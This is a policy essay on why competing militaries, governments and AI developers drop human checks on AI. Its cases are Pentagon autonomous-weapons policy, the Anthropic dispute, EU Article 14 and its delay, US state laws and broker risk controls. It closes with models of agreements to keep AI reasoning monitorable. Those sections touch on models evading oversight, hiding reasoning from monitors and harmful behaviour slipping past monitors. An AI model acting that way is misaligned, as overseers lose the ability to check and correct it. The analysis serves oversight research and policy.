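Congress has considered rules of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved limits on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, while the House version mainly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. Final passage is uncertain, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon study whether using AI weakens soldiers' essential skills. Losing those skills would make human checks less useful, even where the law required them.

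Hegseth applied the same view of speed to defences against drones. In a memo he signed on 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons in operations, but officials will probably refuse fewer requests if they have to explain refusals more carefully than approvals.

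The offices that would catch mistakes are also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete as of April.

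The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the survey shows that a department can commit to oversight in writing without having the people needed to carry it out.

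The Pentagon is preparing for many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants a plan for establishing it by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines two months after he proposed it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the army also intends to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 financial year.

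### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can try to keep a human check in place through its contracts. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models under a contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding which operations it could carry out.

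Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned only broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A more reliable model would weaken his argument about reliability, as it would Horowitz's.

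In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company could therefore lose far more than its own Pentagon contract.

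On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, ruling under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their defence work.

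In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he thought a rehearing was likely.

Neither ruling settles whether an AI may fire without human approval. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A developer can refuse to build autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can then buy from a competitor that agrees. NSPM-11 makes this easier by directing agencies to use several suppliers and sign contracts that stop a company from disabling a system the military depends on.

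The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. Lin found no reason to think the company would sabotage its model, and called Claude no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Their disagreement suggests a military reason to want AI that people can check, since an army that can follow a model's reasoning depends less on trusting the company that built it.

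### What American planners believe about China and Russia

In NSPM-11, the White House claims, without offering evidence, that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. In an assurance game, where each side prefers to keep its checks if it expects the other to do the same, that belief alone can be enough to make an army drop its checks.

Chinese military writing gives some support to this fear. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese armed forces, described officers and strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human thinking, so that they might have to give machines a larger role. But military journals publish many ideas that never become policy, and the Chinese Communist Party has a strong interest in keeping control over its forces.

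China told UN negotiators in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a ban might have little effect. Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that each country should decide for itself how to keep people in control. Neither position shows how often Chinese or Russian officers approve individual attacks.

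### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to make it legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts can still recommend making it a binding protocol.

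About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks were held under a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member, including those with the most to lose from restrictions, can block them. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, but they would probably have to work outside the consensus process to get a treaty without the opponents' agreement.

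Ukraine's forces benefit from drones that can finish an attack on their own. Even so, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine may be willing to accept limits if they also bind Russia, but Russia's opposition makes such a deal hard to arrange.

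A treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other one before a battle. Countries might find it easier to ban weapons that target people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged, because some of the evidence would be visible in how armies used the weapons.

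### Why nuclear launch is the easiest place to keep a person

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden-Xi statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. But keeping this promise puts each country at much less of a military disadvantage than having people approve every shot by an air-defence system would.

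| | Nuclear launch | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes, or much longer if some weapons can survive an attack | Often seconds |
| Number of decisions | No wartime launches since 1945 | Possibly dozens in one attack |
| Likely harm from firing by mistake | A nuclear war | The loss of a friendly aircraft |
| Likely harm from waiting | Small if enough weapons survive | The loss of a ship or base |

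A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so it gains little from launching a few minutes sooner. If it launches because of a false alarm, it could start the war its weapons were supposed to prevent. Each side also benefits when the other keeps a person in control, because otherwise a faulty computer in China, for example, could launch missiles at Washington.

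A false alarm in 1983 shows why a person's wider knowledge matters. A Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not inspect every step of the system's calculations, but he judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles.

A promise to keep people in control of the final decision doesn't fully protect this kind of judgment. If AI systems collect the warnings, estimate the damage and recommend a response, a president with ten minutes to decide may have no other information to use. People would also have to check the evidence he receives.

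The written rules have also become less secure. NSPM-11 rescinded an earlier memorandum and its associated guidance, which had prohibited federal agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't repeat that ban. Future officials who wanted to automate a launch would have one less rule to overturn, though this doesn't mean that the United States intends to do so.

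The pressure would be strongest on a country that feared it couldn't survive a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes concerns that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived. Some analysts expect countermeasures to prevent this. But a government might want to launch faster if it merely believed it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Automation could also appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind.

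The Soviet Union built a system, usually known as the "dead hand", to make retaliation possible even if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and couldn't reach the command, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a protected bunker. Leaders who trusted the system had less reason to fire at the first warning. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the final decision to launch was still left to the crew.

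## Do governments keep human-oversight rules when other countries compete?

A government can stop its companies from undercutting one another by requiring all of them to keep human checks. But it may not do so if it expects companies in other countries to get ahead as a result. Governments would then face the same problem as the two retailers, each preferring that everyone keep the rules but unwilling to be the only one that does.

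### The argument for winning first and regulating later

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win the AI race first and write the rules afterwards. On this view, every extra month of speed in AI development does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

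Abiri finds this view among American politicians and companies. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

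According to Abiri, giving up rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow developers down, and being first adds more security than unregulated AI takes away. He thinks all three are false.

Leads in AI seem to be short. On a ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Abiri concludes that a country would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. But users' preferences are a poor measure of military or scientific ability. Short leads can also support the opposite conclusion, because an official who believes even a brief lead could decide the contest will worry about any delay.

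Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow companies down is less convincing. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under its supervision, which cut the time they needed to get authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included fixed deadlines. Both examples compare slow regulation with faster regulation rather than with no regulation, so they show only that good design can reduce the delay. Abiri accepts that bad design can be expensive, and cites an estimate that America's Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

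Most of Abiri's examples are approvals that a company needs once per product. Human review takes time on every plan, so it could slow companies down much more than the rules he discusses.

Abiri considers the security effects of dropping rules over three periods. In the near term, it removes tools against fake videos and AI-written propaganda, such as labels that show where a video came from. Within a few years, it could make biological weapons easier to build, because nobody would have to test models for dangerous knowledge. Later, countries racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities might deploy systems they can't control. This last danger is the most relevant to human checks, but also the most speculative, as he acknowledges.

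Supporters of racing reply that democracies must build such AI first, so that authoritarian governments don't decide how the world uses it. Abiri answers that a rival can steal or download a system instead of building one, as happened when Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023. This is a good argument for guarding models closely, but a country could guard its models and still let its companies drop human checks.

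### What Europe requires of human overseers

The European Union has gone further than most governments by writing human oversight into a general law on AI. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help the police. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

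The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The Article also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements apply only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate".

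Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that people be able to intervene, so a company could satisfy most of it without anyone approving an AI's plan before the AI acts. But when software identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border or asylum work from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

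The Act would probably not protect the retailer's head of logistics, because a system that picks suppliers and books freight is not on the high-risk list. If the retailer also used AI to choose between job applicants, it would need a competent person to oversee that system.

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the concern that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. Article 14 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring tools for interpreting the output, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require testing whether reviewers catch mistakes.

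### Why Europe postponed the rule

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

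The official reason for the delay is that companies and regulators weren't ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says that the technical standards were late and member countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. The law also says that it does not reduce protection, and the text of Article 14 is unchanged.

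The politicians who promoted the law talked more about competition. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), opens with the aim of strengthening Europe's competitiveness and reducing the burden of regulation. When governments gave their final approval, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for them, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Industry had also lobbied for changes. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the AI Act since early 2025.

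Changes to the delay during negotiations offer some evidence about which reason mattered more. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) explains that the Commission originally wanted the duties to start after it confirmed that standards and other help were available. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that the duties could then have started before December 2027. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. But fixed dates also give companies certainty and prevent late standards from delaying the rules again.

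The EU therefore seems to have wanted lighter digital laws in general to make Europe more competitive, but it postponed these duties when it did because the standards were missing. Neither reason shows that Europe was matching a particular rival. The EU might have delayed a law that companies couldn't yet follow even if America and China had strict rules. It also used the same amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so it was not only trying to remove burdens.

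The delay still has drawbacks. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, Europe's data protection authorities warned against leaving high-risk systems on the market for long periods without the main safeguards. Some systems will be exempt from the new requirements even after the delay ends. A company that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

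The amendment also weakened one duty that supports human checking. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn. The stated reason was the burden on smaller companies.

### Washington objects and the states legislate

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14, and its leaders have argued against creating obstacles for AI companies. On taking office in 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety and called its requirements "onerous". In May of that year, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge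 state AI laws in court.

States passed laws anyway. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. But these two laws require little human checking. Other state rules, which have received less attention, require more:

| State rule | Main requirement | Must a person check first? |
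|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with most reports due within 72 hours | No |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Companies tell people when software makes important decisions about them, and often let them opt out | No, but companies that have people properly review the decisions are exempt |
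| California SB 1120 | Health insurers may not let AI decide that care is medically unnecessary | Yes, a qualified health professional |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | Therapists may not use AI treatment plans without approving them | Yes, a licensed professional |

SB 53 requires developers to plan for catastrophes, including a cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could cause enough damage. Developers must also explain how they handle the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. But the law lets each developer decide how to do this, and a developer could comply without having people approve its AI's plans.

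California's privacy rules come closer to defining a real check. Reviewers must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a person who only clicks "approve" doesn't count. The rules don't require this review, but they encourage it by exempting companies that provide it from the duties on automated decisions.

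Only two rules in the table require a person to check first, and they apply to health insurers and therapists, who don't compete with companies in China. Politicians worry most about China when it comes to advanced models, and the laws on those models mostly require companies to publish information. This pattern fits the idea that foreign competition discourages governments from requiring human checks. But medicine already relied on licensed professionals, so lawmakers may simply have extended a familiar rule. California also rejected a human-checking rule for reasons that had little to do with foreign rivals. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to fire workers, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad.

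### China's rules don't fit a simple race

China has had binding rules on chatbots and similar services since August 2023. Yet in January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the previous administration had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same to its own. He thought it obvious that China would not.

China's rules require many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a service to the public. Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The government's willingness to hold back its leading chatbot shows that it did not care only about speed. Later applicants often got through within weeks, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025.

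China made concessions to its industry. Regulators dropped a requirement in an earlier draft of its rules that every service have a licence, along with a demand for accuracy that companies could not have met. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The government kept control over the content AI systems produce for the public, including a requirement that it reflect "core socialist values".

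The Chinese government therefore seems to give up rules that matter less to it and keep those that protect its own power, even when they slow companies down. We can't infer from this whether it would protect human checks, because security assessments examine a service before its release, and nobody has to approve what the service does afterwards. China's 2021 privacy law is closer to requiring a human check, because it lets people refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a machine made it alone.

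### When strict markets pull others up

Strict rules in one place can also lead to stricter rules elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car pollution. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country and later let other states copy them. Carmakers that had already built cleaner cars for California had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level. Abiri adds that California's later requirement for zero-emission cars helped create Tesla.

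Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies following European rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. Companies do this when the European market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it would cost too much. For example, the EU required new phones to use a standard charging port by the end of 2024, and Apple changed the port on new iPhones everywhere in 2023.

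When companies can easily separate customers by region, some give them different levels of protection. Shortly before the EU's strict privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept them outside much of the law's protection. Microsoft, by contrast, offered the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide.

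Some human checks on AI would probably be the same everywhere, like the charging port, while others could differ by region, like Facebook's terms. A developer that trains a model to reason in readable text for European customers would probably sell the same model elsewhere, because training a second one is expensive. It would probably also keep features such as a stop button or a screen that explains the system's output. But companies using the system can easily have someone read that screen in one place and not in another. A retailer could employ reviewers in Paris and let the same system act alone in Texas.

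The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread AI systems that people can check than to make people check them. That would still be valuable, because companies can review an AI system's reasoning only if developers have kept it readable.

New York's governor deliberately brought the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53, which is already some sign of a California effect in AI law. But a national government can block a state's stricter rules. In June 2025, Trump signed a measure cancelling the permission California needed for its latest zero-emission car rules, and California sued. A government with a large market can also weaken or postpone its own rules, as Europe did, and companies then have less reason to adopt them elsewhere.

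### How American regulators ended a race between brokers

Financial regulators have restored a check that companies had dropped because it took time. Only registered brokers and other members can send orders directly to American stock exchanges, so other traders have to go through one of them. A careful broker first checks that the customer has enough money for the order and that the price is reasonable, with no typing errors such as extra zeros.

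By the late 2000s, computers could do these checks in a fraction of a millisecond, but that was too slow for brokers' high-speed trading customers, which made money by reaching the exchange before anyone else. If two of these firms wanted the same shares at the same price, the first order got them. Some brokers therefore let them send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without going through the broker's checks, a practice that became known as naked access. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated that it accounted for 38 percent of American share trading in 2009.

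A faulty trading program could then send thousands of bad orders before the broker noticed. The broker was responsible for the trades, and if it couldn't pay, the losses could spread to other firms. But the broker faced the same choice as a retailer in the prisoner's dilemma, because if it checked orders first, it might lose its fastest customers to a broker that didn't.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. They must use automated controls that block orders before they reach the exchange if the orders exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks, so a customer can't switch them off to save time. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that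 the controls meet the rule.

This removed most of the advantage of skipping the checks. If every broker's checks take 50 microseconds, no customer loses its place in the queue because of them. Brokers can still compete to make their checks faster, but they can't offer to leave them out. The rule also covers brokers that trade with their own money, so it applied to high-speed firms that had registered as brokers themselves.

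It helped that the SEC had authority over everyone competing. Traders who disliked the rule couldn't get faster access to the New York Stock Exchange by moving to London, because their orders still had to go through a broker under American rules. Exchanges also recorded every order, which gave investigators evidence when something went wrong.

A national rule on AI would have some of these advantages. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a European developer needn't fear that an American one will undercut it there by ignoring Article 14. But the Act can't protect that developer when the two compete for customers in Brazil. It also can't reassure a government that fears a rival's army or research laboratories, because those may never sell anything in Europe.

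The Market Access Rule didn't prevent every disaster. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The loss, far larger than the fine, gave other brokers another reason to take their controls seriously.

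Brokers could accept the rule partly because computers do the checking. People set the limits in advance, but nobody reads each order, and requiring someone to do so would have ended high-speed trading. The SEC's success is therefore good evidence that a government can stop companies from competing by dropping a cheap, automated check. A rule that a person must spend two hours on every plan would cost companies far more, giving them a much stronger reason to fight it or move the work abroad.

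In 2013 Canada introduced requirements similar to the American rule, and the EU banned unchecked access to its exchanges from 2018. Neither took the chance to attract traders with looser standards. Their own markets faced the same danger from faulty programs, so they had reason to require the checks whatever America did.

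## What agreements could hold rivals to checkable AI?

American regulators could make every stockbroker check orders because they had authority over all of them, but nobody has that authority over every AI developer. Rivals who want to keep their AI checkable would therefore have to make an agreement with each other or leave it to their governments to make one. Either way, the agreement will last only if each side expects to do better by keeping it than by secretly breaking it.

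### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two developers promise each other to keep their models' reasoning readable. Each earns R per period if both keep the promise and P if neither does. If one secretly switches to a cheaper design that does more of its reasoning where people can't read it, that developer earns T per period until the other finds out, k periods later. The other then switches too, and both earn P from then on.

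The result depends on how much a developer cares about later earnings. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the current one. If δ is 0.9, $100 next period is worth $90 now. Keeping the promise forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth [(1 − δ^k)·T + δ^k·P]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven. The agreement holds only if the other developer discovers the cheating within six periods. Other figures give different deadlines:

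| Case | T | R | P | δ | Latest discovery that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Cheating is more profitable | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| The future matters less | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 periods |
| The two retailers' prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 0 | −50 | 0.9 | 9 periods |

*All figures are invented.*

A developer that expects the race to end soon has less reason to keep its promise. If it sees a 30 percent chance in each period that somebody will win outright, its δ falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the other side has to discover cheating within a single period to deter it. In an assurance game, T is lower than R, so a developer always does worse by cheating, however late the other side discovers it.

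Rivals might take a long time to discover a change in a model's design. The first public report that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth came only two days before the release, long after the company must have chosen the design. If the report was right, OpenAI still broke no agreement, because it had not promised to avoid the technique. Even after discovering a change, the honest developer can't retaliate at once, because it may need months to train a model with the cheaper design, and those months count towards k.

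False alarms can also end an agreement. If an inspector wrongly accuses somebody in 5 percent of periods, and one accusation ends the agreement, it has a 46 percent chance of collapsing within twelve periods even if nobody cheats. The developers would do better to let the accused explain, or to suspend the agreement for a while instead of ending it.

### Matching the agreement to the cost

Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider three ways to preserve models' written reasoning: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Which is necessary depends on the monitorability tax, an OpenAI term that they use more broadly to mean the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. They compare this cost with the benefit to society.

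An example shows why the size of the cost matters. Suppose five developers each gain $500 million a year from readable reasoning because they have fewer accidents and their customers trust them more. Society as a whole gains $10 billion. Keeping reasoning readable raises a developer's computing bill, and a developer that does so alone also loses $600 million in sales.

| Extra computing bill for each developer | What the developers prefer | What could keep reasoning readable |
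|---|---|---|
| $200 million | That everyone keeps it | An agreement between them |
| $700 million | That everyone drops it | A law |
| $3 billion | That everyone drops it | A law, but it would cost more than it is worth |

*All figures are invented.*

An agreement between developers can protect them from losing sales to each other, but it can't reduce the computing bill for readable reasoning. If that bill alone is larger than each developer's own benefit, they would all rather give up readable reasoning together, even if they trusted each other. A law requiring it could still be worthwhile because most of the benefit goes to other people. If foreign developers outside the law's reach could take the sales, governments would also need an international agreement.

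Nobody knows how much less efficient AI will be if its reasoning stays readable. In an informal poll by the same researchers, the median estimate among people who work on technical AI safety was that hidden reasoning would make AI ten times as efficient by the time it matches human abilities, though answers varied enormously. By the earlier conversion of efficiency into time, a tenfold disadvantage would put a developer 15 to 25 months behind. One of the researchers guessed that readable reasoning would probably lose out if the disadvantage was more than about threefold, or 7 to 12 months.

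Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever the cost turns out to be. Developers should improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results. Governments should prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them. Outside researchers should work on overseeing new kinds of AI in case efforts to preserve current designs fail.

### How each side could verify compliance

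Companies in a voluntary agreement could let an outside organisation question their engineers, and could give employees a confidential way to report violations. A government can go further by demanding documents, inspecting code and fining a company that lies. International agreements are the hardest to verify because a country may not let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

Harack and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether governments will sign an agreement can depend on how well they can verify compliance. Researchers have suggested many ways to do this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and notes that one source lists up to a hundred measures.

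Many such measures would not help protect readable reasoning. Satellites can find a large data centre and inspectors can count its chips, but the same chips can train a model whose reasoning people can read or one whose reasoning is hidden. Inspectors would need to know how the developer designed and trained the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as promising for many kinds of agreement, partly because governments have used them before. They could reveal a model's design without the developer having to hand over its plans. But engineers in countries that punish leaks may be too afraid to speak.

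The same paper describes monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult, because inspectors would first have to know where all the copies are. One possible solution is to secure a data centre so well that the model can't leave it, then watch that data centre closely. In the longer term, an AI that both sides trust might inspect a model and report only whether it complies. No such system exists that the United States and China would both accept, so an agreement made now would have to rely mostly on people.

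### What developers could disclose

Developers could give each other some assurance even without an agreement, by publishing the same information about their models. Recent proposals differ in what they would have a company report and who would see it:

| Proposal | What developers would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | How much reasoning their designs can hide, test results and a policy on new designs | Outside reviewers, then the public |
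| Davies and Bearman | Five indicators of monitorability | The public, with raw reasoning only for approved outsiders |
| Frontier Model Forum | Results of monitorability tests | The public |
| EU code of practice | Monitorability, as part of a report on each model | The EU's AI Office |

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is the most useful proposal for detecting a change of design early. It asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months before, including prototypes that only their own staff use. If an unreadable design works well, its developer will find it much easier to abandon at the prototype stage than after building a product on it.

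Companies could disclose a model's depth without publishing its design by giving the depth as a multiple of that of a model anyone can download. Outside evaluators could confirm the figure by interviewing employees. Redwood Research also suggests comparing how much a new design improves a model's overall score with how much it improves the score when the model can't write any reasoning. If the overall score rises by 5 points but the score without written reasoning rises by 12, the model has probably improved mainly at reasoning it doesn't write down. Better models usually improve on both scores, so a company would compare the two gains with the past trend.

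Under the proposal, companies would also explain in advance what evidence they would need before using a less readable design, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability. They would disclose roughly how many researchers and how much computing power they devote to such designs. Rivals could then learn of a change well before a release, but the disclosures could also alarm them into expanding their own work on less readable designs.

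In November 2026, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman updated *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The July version had asked developers to give outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to report four indicators. The update counts that access, together with details of the model's design, as an indicator too. Davies and his earlier co-author, Oliver Guest, had scored 21 candidates by how informative each one was, how easily outsiders could verify it and how willing companies might be to report it. The final five cover:

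- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the design
- whether a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
- whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitors
- how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions

Davies and Bearman compared these five indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three companies fully reported the last indicator and only partly reported the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible because at least one company has already reported each indicator, but for four of the five this is true only if partial reports count. The companies also use different tests, so readers can't tell from the reports whose models are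 easiest to monitor.

OpenAI's report on Astra is a good test of whether disclosure restrains a company. OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman point out that this suggests a company's concern for its reputation may not be enough to make it preserve readable reasoning. But the admission let rivals, researchers and politicians know about the decline. Google DeepMind later said that its Gemini 4 Argon model was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still readable.

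The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief is less demanding. It recommends that companies develop standard tests, publish the results where appropriate, and use them when choosing a design. For example, a company might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The brief allows other considerations to override several of its recommendations, so a company could abandon readable reasoning without clearly going against them.

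The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish the raw reasoning, because they might then train their models to write reasoning that looks good to the public. Companies could still let a few approved outsiders read it in confidence, as Davies and Bearman propose.

The EU's code of practice already turns the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing to the AI Office, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it makes its promises to an authority with legal powers over AI models. The filing does less to reassure competitors, who don't automatically get to read it. The AI Office could help by publishing a few comparable figures from every company's filing.

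### Can competitors legally make such a deal?

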